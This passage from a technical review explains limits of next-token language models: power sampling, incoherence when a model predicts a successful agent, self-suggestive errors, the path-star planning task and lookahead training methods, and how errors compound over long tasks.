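| Outcome training | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The first three rows use the same network, so the differences between them come entirely from how outputs are chosen. Low temperature alone gives most of the gain, despite its theoretical fault. The comparison with outcome training is less informative outside mathematics, because that model was trained only on mathematics problems. Power sampling generated almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) replaces the repeated rewriting with an approximation that needs less computation and still takes later tokens into account.

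These gains depend on likely text also tending to be correct. Karan and Du got their best results with α = 4 rather than the largest possible power, and they note that maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning. In the Lisbon example, if the text beginning with B described the trip that arrived late, a perfect search for the likeliest text would choose that trip every time.

### Acting by predicting a successful agent

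One way to bring in a goal is to ask the predictor what someone who reached it would have done. The Decision Transformer, a design from 2021, does this with records of past runs, each marked with its return. To make it act, a program enters a high return and lets the model predict the next action. Prompting a language model with "The following solution is by an expert" works in a similar spirit. If a run simply succeeds or fails, the rule for choosing an action a in situation s is

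p(a | s, success) ∝ p(a | s) × p(success | s, a)

The last factor rates each action by how often it led to success in the records. This rating is correct if the people in the records also make the later decisions, but it can be badly wrong if the model makes them.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show this with a three-round card game. In each round the player chooses a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and any that starts with a diamond but includes a heart always loses. The best strategy is therefore to play diamonds throughout.

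Suppose that the training records come from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond go on to play two more only a quarter of the time, so they win 1/4 of their games, while those who start with a heart win 1/2. Among the winners, the share that started with a diamond is

P(diamond | win) = (½ × ¼) / (½ × ¼ + ½ × ½) = 1/3

A perfect predictor asked to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two times out of three. It would win every game it started with a diamond, because every winner who started that way played two more diamonds and the model would do the same. It still usually avoids that opening because random players handled it badly.

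Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, trace it to confusing two questions: which action leads to success if the players in the records make the later choices, and which does if the model itself makes them. Conditioning on success answers the first question, but an agent needs an answer to the second.

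Training the model on games it has played and won helps, whereas more records of random play would only confirm the figure of 1/3. In the model's own games, a diamond opening wins every time and a heart opening wins half the time, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond opening.

| Player | Probability of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 37.5% |
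| Model predicting a winner | 1/3 | 66.7% |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 75.0% |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 83.3% |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 90.0% |
| After four rounds | 8/9 | 94.4% |

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any decision problem with finitely many situations, actions and steps, and a single success or failure at the end. The proof assumes that the starting policy gives every action a nonzero probability in every situation. In the card game, a model that always took its most probable action would violate this assumption. It would start every game with a heart, win half of them, and never learn from a winning game that started with a diamond.

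Removing the incoherence does not by itself make a policy optimal. Karwowski and Douglas define a coherent policy as one whose choices respond consistently to the results of its own later play, but the strength of that response can vary. A player who chose first cards in proportion to their true chances of winning, 1 for a diamond and 1/2 for a heart, would be coherent but still start with a heart a third of the time. Karwowski and Douglas also prove that retraining is equivalent to lowering a temperature when the effects of actions are certain, which explains why further rounds keep improving the policy. This temperature controls how strongly success affects each choice, unlike the decoding temperature, which controls how sharp the next-token probabilities are.

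Douglas and colleagues trained a transformer with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, then had it play a random opponent by predicting a winner's moves. With a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, it averaged 0.71 when moving first. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 after the first round, then rose to 4.63 after the second. This doesn't contradict the theory, under which incoherence is guaranteed to vanish only in the limit. But the experiment gives stronger support to the claim that this training improves performance than to the claim that it does so by reducing incoherence.

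A different problem arises when the target is a high return rather than simple success. Suppose that one way of booking trips always saves 100 euros, while another saves 300 euros half the time and costs an extra 400 the other half. Only the second ever saves 300 euros in the records, so a perfect predictor asked for a trip that saved 300 euros will choose it every time and lose 50 euros on average. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows that Decision Transformers fail in such gambles even with infinite data, because the records of high returns include lucky runs. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes these failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the quantity the agent should maximise. When the two match, imitating successes improves the policy but can be too cautious, as in the card game.

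### When a model treats its own actions as evidence

In the card game, the training records contain everything the players knew. A second failure appears when the records leave out something the decision-maker knew. Douglas and colleagues describe a stock trader who can always tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. The trader buys before a rise, sells before a fall and makes a profit every time. Rises and falls are equally common, and the records show only the trades and the profits.

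A perfect predictor of these records gives buying and selling a probability of 1/2 each. After the expert trader buys, it correctly predicts a profit with certainty, because the purchase reveals that the trader expected a rise. If the model makes the choice instead and picks "buy" at random, the choice reveals nothing about the share, so the true chance of a profit is 1/2. But the model still predicts a profit with certainty, because the text is the same as if the trader had bought.

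Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors auto-suggestive delusions and explain them in terms of causes. The hidden information influences both the expert's action and its result, so seeing the action tells an observer something about the hidden information. An action that the model chose without that information should count as an intervention, written do(buy), which has effects but provides no evidence about what came before:

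P(rise | buy) = 1, but P(rise | do(buy)) = 1/2

A language model processes its own earlier tokens in the same way as tokens from other sources, so in general it computes the first quantity when the task requires the second.

Over a long run, the false evidence can outweigh real evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A somewhat unreliable expert, who knows which is best, plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. An imitator that doesn't know which is best starts by giving each machine a probability of 1/5. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its own choice as the expert's, the probability that machine 3 is the best becomes

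(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 1/3

The failed attempt has made machine 3 look better. If the imitator ignores the choice and learns only from the result, the probability that machine 3 is the best falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 4 × 0.75), or about 8%. In one simulated run where the imitator treated its choices as evidence, it played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. It also settled on a wrong machine in another such run, but found the best one in a third. In all three runs where it treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine.

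Training on the model's own attempts removes the delusion, since half the purchases in those attempts would be followed by a loss, but it does not supply the missing information. Douglas and colleagues demonstrate this with a padlock of 15 switches. Ten always have the same correct setting, while the correct settings of the other five change from game to game. A small transformer learned from experts who always knew the full code. After further training on its own attempts, the gap between its predictions of success and the true chances fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

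Ortega and colleagues describe another remedy, in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts then says what the right action would have been. Recorded demonstrations cannot replace the expert, however many are collected. Once the model departs from a recording, that recording no longer shows what would happen next, and another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a case with different hidden facts.

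### From small games to language models

The Decision Transformer experiments used tiny networks and artificial games, so their results don't show how large either effect would be in a modern language model. The arguments depend on how the data was produced and how a program uses the predictions, not on the architecture, so they apply to any predictor that meets their assumptions. Language models meet some of these assumptions only roughly.

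Predictor-policy incoherence is the harder of the two to apply to language models. In the card game, the model conditions exactly on winning, but no theory yet describes how a prompt that asks for expert work influences a language model. Karwowski and Douglas call the relation between such prompting, reinforcement learning and their formal conditioning an open problem. The prediction for language models is therefore qualitative. A model trained only to imitate people of mixed ability may avoid an approach that needs several good steps in a row, even if it could carry out every step.

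Auto-suggestive delusions carry over more directly, because writers constantly draw on knowledge they leave out of their text. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". In the training text, a stated author is usually the real one, so the model then continues as if Maxwell wrote the paper. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the model's observations reveal the hidden facts. For example, an agent that opens the paper and reads the author's name has little reason to rely on a guess.

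Some experiments on current models fit this account, though only indirectly. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted a model's written reasoning in a grid task and added a sentence saying that the model had looked at the grid again and that its second choice of move was correct. The sentence contained no new information. They analyzed 201 cases in which the added move differed from the one the model had originally gone on to make. The model switched to the added move every time it had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. Comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form indicated that the content mattered more than the interruption. The result shows that unsupported text in a model's reasoning can redirect its actions. Because the researchers wrote the sentence, the result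 doesn't show how often a model misleads itself with its own guesses.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that the same remedy, training a model on its own outputs as reinforcement learning does, also reduces both failures in language models, but they had not tested this on full-scale models. Their proof covers repeated training in one environment with accurate feedback, not a new environment where other facts are hidden. Instruction tuning on expert answers lacks this feedback, and if the experts knew things that the prompt left out, it can teach a model to write with the experts' confidence but without their knowledge.

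## How training on correct prefixes can leave planning unlearned

A perfect next-token predictor would account for where each token leads, but training may never get close to one. Teacher forcing, which always shows the model the correct start of an answer during training, can contribute to this problem. The model may learn to continue an answer without learning how to start one. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small path-finding task to isolate this problem, and researchers have since used it to test several alternatives to plain next-token training.

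### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one start node and several arms of equal length leading away from it. The model receives the graph, the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out that arm. In the following example from *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024), the start is 4 and the goal is 7.

```
      9 → 1 → 3
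    ↗
  4 → 8 → 2 → 7
    ↘
      5 → 10 → 6
```

The correct answer is 4, 8, 2, 7. Instead of this picture, the model gets a list of the edges in random order, such as 2→7, 4→5, 1→3, 8→2, 10→6, 4→9, 5→10, 4→8, 9→1. The node numbers are random and differ from graph to graph, so the numbers themselves don't indicate the correct path.

The model can find the answer by following all three arms and keeping the one that ends at 7. Working backwards is easier because only one edge leads into each node, so 7 leads back to 2, 2 to 8, and 8 to the start. With either method, the model has to work out which arm leads to 7 before it writes "8", the only step that involves a choice.

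### Why the first node is hard to learn

With teacher forcing, the model predicts each node from the graph and the correct nodes before it.

| Correct nodes shown | Node to predict | What is enough to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | Tracing the arm between 7 and the start |
| 4, 8 | 2 | Finding the edge that starts at 8 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | Finding the edge that starts at 2 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call the method in the last two rows the Clever Hans cheat. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof, but in fact it stopped when it noticed involuntary cues from its trainer. The model likewise gets most of the path right by using the part of the answer it has just seen.

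Looking up an edge is simple, so Bachmann and Nagarajan expect a network to master it early in training. From then on, the network learns nothing more from predicting 2 and 7, because those predictions have almost no loss. They would have been useful without the shown nodes, because the network would have to predict 2 from the graph alone by finding the node that leads to 7, the first step of the backward solution. More training graphs don't solve the problem, since the lookup works on all of them.

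Bachmann and Nagarajan call the remaining token, the 8, the indecipherable token. Its loss depends only on the final result of a chain of steps. If one step is wrong, the chain ends at an arbitrary node, so a method that is almost right scores no better than a useless one. Suppose the solution takes four steps and the network could use any of ten operations for each. Only one of the 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations works. If the training data supervised each step separately, the network would need to try at most 4 × 10 = 40 operations.

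Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the time needed to learn the first node therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps. They name exceptions. Because every backward step in this task is the same operation, a network that tends to repeat one operation would have only ten options to try. A pretrained model may also have learned path-finding from worked examples.

The training loss barely reflects the failure. If the graph has two arms of 20 nodes each, counting the start, a model that guesses the first node after the start and looks up the rest has a total loss of log 2 = 0.693. That averages only 0.036 over the 19 predicted nodes, although half of the model's answers are wrong.

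### What the experiments found

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained three models on 200,000 graphs of a given shape and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models were a small transformer trained from scratch, a pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which carries a running memory through the text instead of using attention. The table shows the share of new graphs for which each model produced the whole path correctly. Arm lengths include the start node.

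| Graph | Guessing an arm | Small transformer | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

The models had difficulty fitting even the training graphs when those graphs had 20 arms. On the other shapes, they fitted the training graphs fully but did no better than guessing on new graphs, so they had memorised the first nodes of the training graphs instead of learning how to find them.

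To check for the cheat, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first node. In the example, they might show the models 4 and 5 when the goal is 7. The models then followed that arm to its end in 96% to 100% of cases, except on the 20-arm graphs. Given the correct first node, the small transformer completed even 40-node arms almost without error. The failure therefore happens at the first choice, rather than through errors that build up gradually over a long output.

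Training the models to write the path backwards, as 7, 2, 8, 4, let them find each node with a simple lookup. All three models then solved at least 96% of new graphs with up to ten arms. This shows that next-token training can teach the individual steps, but not that a network can learn to carry out all of them internally before it writes anything.

Teacherless training tests that directly. The model still predicts the path in the normal order, but identical placeholder tokens replace the correct nodes in its input, both in training and in use. Trained this way, GPT-2 Large solved 98% to 100% of graphs with two, five or ten arms of five nodes, and 98.8% of graphs with two arms of ten nodes. It learned the later nodes first, as expected if it worked backwards from the goal. But the method was unreliable. GPT-2 Large solved no graphs with arms of 20 nodes or with 20 arms, the small transformer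 learned only the easiest shape, and Mamba learned none. The successful runs used the same network and graphs as the failed runs with teacher forcing, so they are strong evidence that showing the model the correct nodes caused those failures.

In a further experiment, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, with the rest of the path removed from the task. It again scored at chance, for example 50.2% with two arms and 10.4% with ten. The first node is therefore hard to learn on its own. The cheat takes away the help that the later nodes could have given, but it does not seem to actively interfere with learning the first node.

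### Why search cannot recover the missing plan

Search can help when a model's probabilities contain useful information that step-by-step generation misses, but the probabilities of a model that has learned only the cheat contain no information about which arm is correct. The model gives each of the three first nodes a probability of about 1/3 and then follows the chosen arm with near certainty, so all three paths have a probability of about 1/3. Beam search and power sampling compare these path probabilities, so they have no basis for preferring the path to 7.

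Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no procedure added after training can fix this failure. That holds if the procedure relies on the model's own judgement, but a program that checks whether a path ends at 7 could try each arm in turn and would need at most three attempts. The check would provide the information that the model lacks. With ten three-way choices in a row and a check only at the end, however, the program might have to try up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths.

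### Is next-token training to blame?

Frydenlund argues in two papers that the task shows less about next-token training than it seems to. In the first, Frydenlund reproduced the failure with two million training graphs per setting, then varied how the task was presented. When the edge list kept each arm together and the question came before the graph, all 44 training runs succeeded. This is weak evidence of planning, because the first node is then always the same distance before the goal in the text, so a model can find it by position.

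With fully shuffled edges, ordinary language models, where each position can read only earlier ones, failed in every run. Frydenlund's model that read the graph in both directions and then wrote the path one token at a time, trained with teacher forcing, learned the task in up to 45% of runs. A larger model that read both the graph and the answer in both directions, and was trained to fill in hidden nodes, succeeded in at least 91% of runs. In these experiments, each training batch showed the same graph with more than one goal, which makes memorisation harder. Frydenlund also proved that an ordinary transformer can represent a solution, so these models fail because training doesn't find it.

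Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then got ordinary language models to learn the task with shuffled edges. The models were small and saw 100 million freshly generated graphs, so memorising them was no use. They still failed on the standard task, but several changes to the training data made small graphs learnable:

- hiding or replacing some of the correct nodes shown during training
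- naming a random node on the correct arm in the question, instead of always its last one
- mixing graphs with arms of different lengths
- training on branching trees and testing on ordinary path-star graphs.

When the question names a random node, the Clever Hans cheat is still fully available, so blocking the cheat can't be necessary for learning the task. Frydenlund argues that these changes help because they break the task into easier ones, whereas the standard task always asks for the full chain. If the question names 2 instead of 7, the model needs only one backward step, rather than two, to find 8, and what it learns from the short version helps with the longer one.

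These successes were fragile. Naming a random node worked in only 3 of 20 runs with a fixed training set and the original format, and none of the methods scaled well to more or longer arms. Frydenlund observes that every successful method seems to break up the task, but does not explain why this is necessary.

Letting the model write intermediate text did not always help either. Models easily learned to write the arm backwards first when the training data showed them how. But when they could list the arm's nodes in any order before answering, they did not discover the backward order and often failed. When another experiment required them to write the first and last node of every arm, they could identify both sets of nodes but usually couldn't match them up, even though following an arm involves no choice. Frydenlund concludes that the hard part is reconstructing an arm from shuffled edges,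 not planning. But in this task the model has to reconstruct the arm internally to look ahead, so the distinction matters mainly for tasks where consequences are easier to work out.

Although the two sides reach different conclusions, both hold that the model fails because nothing in its training teaches it the intermediate steps. Frydenlund's results refute the claim that next-token prediction cannot teach this task, since some of the successful changes affected only the data. They leave open the weaker claim that teacher forcing can waste information a model needs to plan.

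No one yet knows how far this carries over to ordinary text. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that a model trained on novels would learn to resolve plot twists but not to set them up. Frydenlund expects complex tasks to suffer far less than the path-star task. None of them tested these predictions. Large text collections contain many problems in both short and long versions, some with worked solutions, so they may provide the easier tasks that path-star training lacks.

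Results from larger pretrained models partly support both sides. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models on path-star graphs in the standard way. The 1-billion-parameter model scored at chance on all four graph shapes. The 3-billion-parameter model solved every test graph with two or five arms of five nodes, but stayed at chance with 20 arms (5%) and with two arms of ten nodes (50%).

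### Training models to predict further ahead

Several methods keep next-token prediction and add a second training target that depends on later parts of the text. In multi-token prediction, the network has extra output layers, called heads, that predict tokens further ahead. The loss is

−Σₜ Σₖ log p(xₜ₊ₖ | x₁, …, xₜ)

where k runs from 1, the ordinary next token, up to the furthest token predicted. In the example, when the model has seen only the start node, one head must predict 8, another 2 and a third 7. The head for 2 cannot use the edge that starts at 8, because the model has not seen the 8 yet. Developers can discard the extra heads after training, so the model then generates text as usual.

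In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on graphs with two arms and found that multi-token prediction works only if the heads predict tokens far enough ahead.

| Training | Arms of 6 nodes | Arms of 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 45% | 45% |
| One extra head | 66% | 48% |
| Two extra heads | 89% | 46% |
| Three extra heads | 98% | 47% |
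| Four extra heads | 97% | 48% |
| Summary of later nodes | 100% | 100% |

The last row shows their own method, future summaries. A single extra head predicts which tokens will appear later, without their order. With a_v = 1 if token v appears in the chosen stretch of later text and 0 if it does not, and s_v for the predicted probability that it does, the added loss is

−Σᵥ wᵥ [aᵥ log sᵥ + (1 − aᵥ) log(1 − sᵥ)]

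The weights wᵥ can give more importance to informative words. At the start node in the example, the head should assign high probabilities to nodes 2 and 7 and low probabilities to all others. One head can therefore cover an arm of any length.

Such a list is less useful when much of the later text is unrelated to the current passage. Mahajan and colleagues therefore also trained a second language model to read text from right to left. The extra head learns to predict that model's hidden state, and the added loss is the squared distance between the prediction and the actual state. In a task where each sequence joined several unrelated groups of tokens, this learned summary always sped up training, while the word list no longer helped when there were more than six groups.

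Thankaraj and colleagues change the training text instead of the network. Their method, Trelawney, copies a later part of the text to an earlier point and puts it between two special markers. For example, the path 4, 8, 2, 7 can become 4, [2], 8, 2, 7, where the brackets stand for the markers. The model then learns to find 2 from the goal and 8 from 2, each of which takes a single step backward along the path. Training uses the usual next-token loss but leaves out the prediction of the opening marker. Half of the training examples stay unchanged.

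With this training, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model solved all graphs with arms of five nodes, even with 20 arms and without writing a subgoal first. On graphs with two arms of ten nodes, its accuracy stayed at about 50% in ordinary generation, but reached 91% when a program inserted the opening marker and the model wrote its own subgoal. The 3-billion-parameter model solved these graphs without a subgoal.

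Thankaraj and colleagues found that training this way did little harm to ordinary prediction on Wikipedia text. Results for short stories were mixed. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred the new model's stories to an ordinarily trained model's in only 40% of comparisons, mostly because of the new model's endings. When the user specified a later sentence that the story should reach, GPT-4 preferred the new model's stories in 77% of comparisons. In those comparisons, the ordinary model received the goal through example prompts.

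Next-latent prediction adds a target inside the network. In the version by Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a small helper network receives the model's current final hidden state and the true next token, and predicts the next hidden state. It can repeat this for several steps. The full loss is

L = L_next-token + λ₁ L_state + λ₂ L_KL

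L_state measures the distance between predicted and actual hidden states, and L_KL measures how much the token probabilities computed from them differ. The λs set the weight of each term. In the path-star task, the helper receives the true next node, 8, but not the edge list. It can predict a state from which the model can produce 2 only if the earlier hidden state already contains information about what follows 8. The training therefore encourages the model to work out more of the path in advance.

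Teoh and colleagues report that next-latent prediction solved close to 100% of graphs with two arms of ten nodes, five arms of five nodes, and seven arms of seven nodes. They used enough prediction steps to reach the goal from the start node. Multi-token prediction with the same reach did not solve all three shapes. In Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, next-latent prediction with a single step raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8%. With eight steps, its advantage over multi-token prediction almost disappeared, with next-latent prediction at 58.7% and multi-token prediction at 57.3%.

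The methods so far do not require extra computation before the model answers. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) adds it with a method called latent lookahead. The model feeds its final hidden state back in as if it were another token, and does this τ times without writing anything. Training adds a loss of −log p for each of the next τ correct tokens, with each token predicted from one of these hidden states. Each state can attend to all the others, so information about a later token can change the prediction of an earlier one.

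Noci and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on tasks that require looking ahead, though not on path-star graphs. They compared latent lookahead with ordinary training and with adding the same number of blank "pause" tokens.

| Task | Next token only | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9 × 9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA (connections in a graph) | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
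| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

The gain on mazes is about six of 200 test mazes and could be chance, but the Sudoku gains are large. A 32-layer transformer with ordinary training solved only 80% of the small Sudokus, so a deeper network alone does not explain the difference. Lookahead adds τ sequential passes through the network, both in training and whenever the trained model uses it. In these experiments τ was as high as 70.

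### Results in larger language models

In large models, the gains are much smaller and less consistent than in the path-finding experiments. Mahajan and colleagues note that multi-token prediction has already been used in large systems, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3. To compare training methods directly, they pretrained 8-billion-parameter models on the same trillion tokens. The multi-token prediction models had one extra prediction head, and in DeepSeek's variant that head also received the true token just before the one it had to predict. The mathematics and programming scores are the share of problems for which at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

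| Benchmark | Next token | Multi-token | DeepSeek variant | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 71.8% | 73.6% | 61.7% | 76.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder ones) | 53.1% | 55.2% | 42.6% | 55.9% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6% | 67.8% | 70.4% | 70.5% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2% | 30.9% | 33.5% | 35.1% |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7% | 67.2% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
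| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8% | 54.1% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

Multi-token prediction helped with programming but hurt mathematics. The learned summary did best overall, although its lead over next-token training on MATH was within the margin of error and it was slightly worse on GSM8K. It also needs a second model of the same size that reads backwards, which roughly doubles the computation. Mahajan and colleagues matched the amount of data but not the computation, so using the extra computation in another way might achieve part of the gain. A model can also improve on these benchmarks for reasons other than better lookahead.

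Teoh and colleagues measured how much next-latent and multi-token prediction worsened ordinary next-token prediction in models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens of web text. They report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. Perplexity was 10.52 for next-token training, 10.83 for next-latent prediction with one step, and 10.90 for multi-token prediction with one extra token. Next-latent prediction thus raised the loss by only 0.03 per token. Average accuracy on general benchmarks hardly changed, at 58.8% for next-token training and 59.2% for the best next-latent model. That model looked only two steps ahead, far fewer than in the path-star experiments. Next-latent training with one step was as fast as ordinary training, but eight steps cut the speed by almost half.

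The clearest benefit in these models was faster generation. The helper network can propose several tokens at once, and the main model can check them in a single pass. This made generation up to 3.3 times as fast, compared with at most 1.75 times for multi-token prediction with up to two extra tokens.

Latent lookahead has shown no comparable benefit in pretrained models. Noci and colleagues added it to models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters while training them further on mathematics and logic problems. The results were mixed and overall about the same as with ordinary training, and the models seemed to have difficulty learning to look ahead at all.

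## How errors build up over a long run

On path-star graphs, the models failed at a single step that they had never learned. A model that has learned every step can still fail on a long task, because each step is another chance to make a small mistake.

### The compounding argument

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, gave the best-known version of this argument in 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Suppose that a model makes an error at each step with probability e, that errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. The chance of getting one step right is 1 − e, the chance of getting two right is (1 − e)², and over L steps

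P(success) = (1 − e)ᴸ

Setting this equal to ½ gives the length at which half of all runs succeed, L = ln ½ / ln(1 − e), or roughly 0.693/e.

| Error rate per step | Success over 200 steps | Half-success length |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.4% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 81.9% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 98.0% | 6,931 steps |

The same formula also supports a more optimistic conclusion. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that once a model is accurate, small gains per step greatly lengthen the tasks it can finish. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a single-step test, but it makes the half-success length about ten times as long. LeCun's argument shows that success falls exponentially with length when e is fixed, but it gives no reason to expect e to stay fixed from one generation of models to the next.

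### Testing the assumptions

The formula holds even when errors are not independent, provided e is defined carefully. The chance of a flawless run is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − e_L), where eᵢ is the chance of an error at step i when all the earlier steps were right. Independence matters when someone measures an average error rate and applies it to every run. Suppose a model never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, which would predict that 13% of 200-step runs are flawless. The actual figure is 51%, because the errors are concentrated in runs that would mostly have failed anyway.

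Steps also differ in difficulty. If a 200-token answer contains ten real decisions with a 5% error rate each, and the model always gets the other 190 tokens right, it succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Adding a thousand easy tokens would not change this. Path-star graphs are an extreme case, with only one real decision however long the arms are. The L in the formula should therefore count only the steps where the model could plausibly go wrong, which may be far fewer than the tokens in the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan also assume a single correct response when they write the argument out, but most requests have many acceptable answers, and an unexpected word is often harmless.

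For agents, the most important assumption is that they never recover from errors. If a model notices and fully repairs a share r of its errors, its effective error rate is e(1 − r). Repairing nine errors in ten reduces a 1% rate to 0.1%, which raises the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to half from 69 to 693. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that a model whose individual steps are accurate may have learned a good plan, which a program could recover by checking the model's output and backtracking after an error.

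Repair doesn't help with errors that cannot be undone, such as deleting a file the user wanted to keep. If one error in ten is of this kind, a model with a 1% error rate still has a half-success length of 693 steps, even if it repairs every other error. For breaches of a hard constraint, the compounding formula applies without the discount for recovery.

### What imitation-learning theory adds

Researchers in robotics studied the same problem before language models existed. A system that learns by imitating recordings of an expert sees, during training, only the situations the expert got into. After its first mistake, it may be in a situation that no recording covers, where its error rate could be anything.

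Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose the learner errs with probability ε at each step in the expert's situations, and each bad step costs 1. In the worst case, a first mistake at step t spoils all the remaining steps. The expected cost over a run of T steps is then at most

εT + ε(T − 1) + … + ε = εT(T + 1)/2

which grows with the square of the horizon. With ε = 0.001, the bound is 20 spoiled steps in a run of 200 and 80 in a run of 400. A learner that could always get back on course after one bad step would spoil only 0.2 and 0.4 steps on average. The quadratic growth comes from counting every spoiled step. If the run only succeeds or fails as a whole, the loss is at most 1, and the chance of any mistake is at most εT, which grows in proportion to the length.

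Both bounds treat ε as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead study how many demonstrations a learner needs. They prove that this number need not depend on the horizon if the learner trains with the log loss, the same loss used for next-token prediction. Their result requires that the model can represent the expert's policy, that the total reward for a run stays within a fixed range however long the run is, and that the policy does not become harder to learn as the horizon grows. The last condition can hold when the model uses the same weights at every step.

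The reason is that longer demonstrations contain more examples. If training on a certain number of 200-step runs brings the error rate down to 0.05% per step, and training on the same number of 2,000-step runs brings it down to 0.005%, the chance of a flawless run is 90% in both cases. This is consistent with the compounding formula, because e shrinks as L grows. But the guarantee only covers runs like those in the training data, so it does not apply to a model that was trained on short runs and then has to work for much longer.

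The requirement that the model can represent the expert also matters. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study models that cannot represent the target distribution. They compare the trained model with the best one the same architecture could have produced, and prove that the gap can grow with text length under any next-token-style objective. A learner with unlimited computation could avoid this growth.

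A toy case shows how minimizing the loss can select a poor model. Suppose half of all texts consist of ten As and the other half of ten Bs, and the model has no memory, so it must use the same probabilities at every position. The loss is lowest when it gives A and B a probability of ½ each. This model writes a valid text only 0.2% of the time (2 × 0.5¹⁰). A model with the same limitation that always wrote A would produce a valid text every time, but its loss is infinite because it gives the B texts a probability of zero. The failure requires both a limited architecture and a loss that favors a poor model under that limitation. A transformer can easily remember its first letter, so in practice the failure depends on what a transformer cannot keep track of.

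### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Failures on long tasks could come from bad planning or from mistakes in carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning. Their prompt contains a dictionary that pairs many common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. The model doesn't have to decide which words to look up, and the dictionary contains all the knowledge it needs.

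With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant error rate of 1% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Larger models lasted considerably longer than smaller ones, even though the individual steps were easy for both.

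The researchers also found that accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. They scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so one wrong total did not make the next turn wrong by default. To test whether the drop came from the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfectly accurate. Accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, and larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from next-token training, since a transcript full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum.

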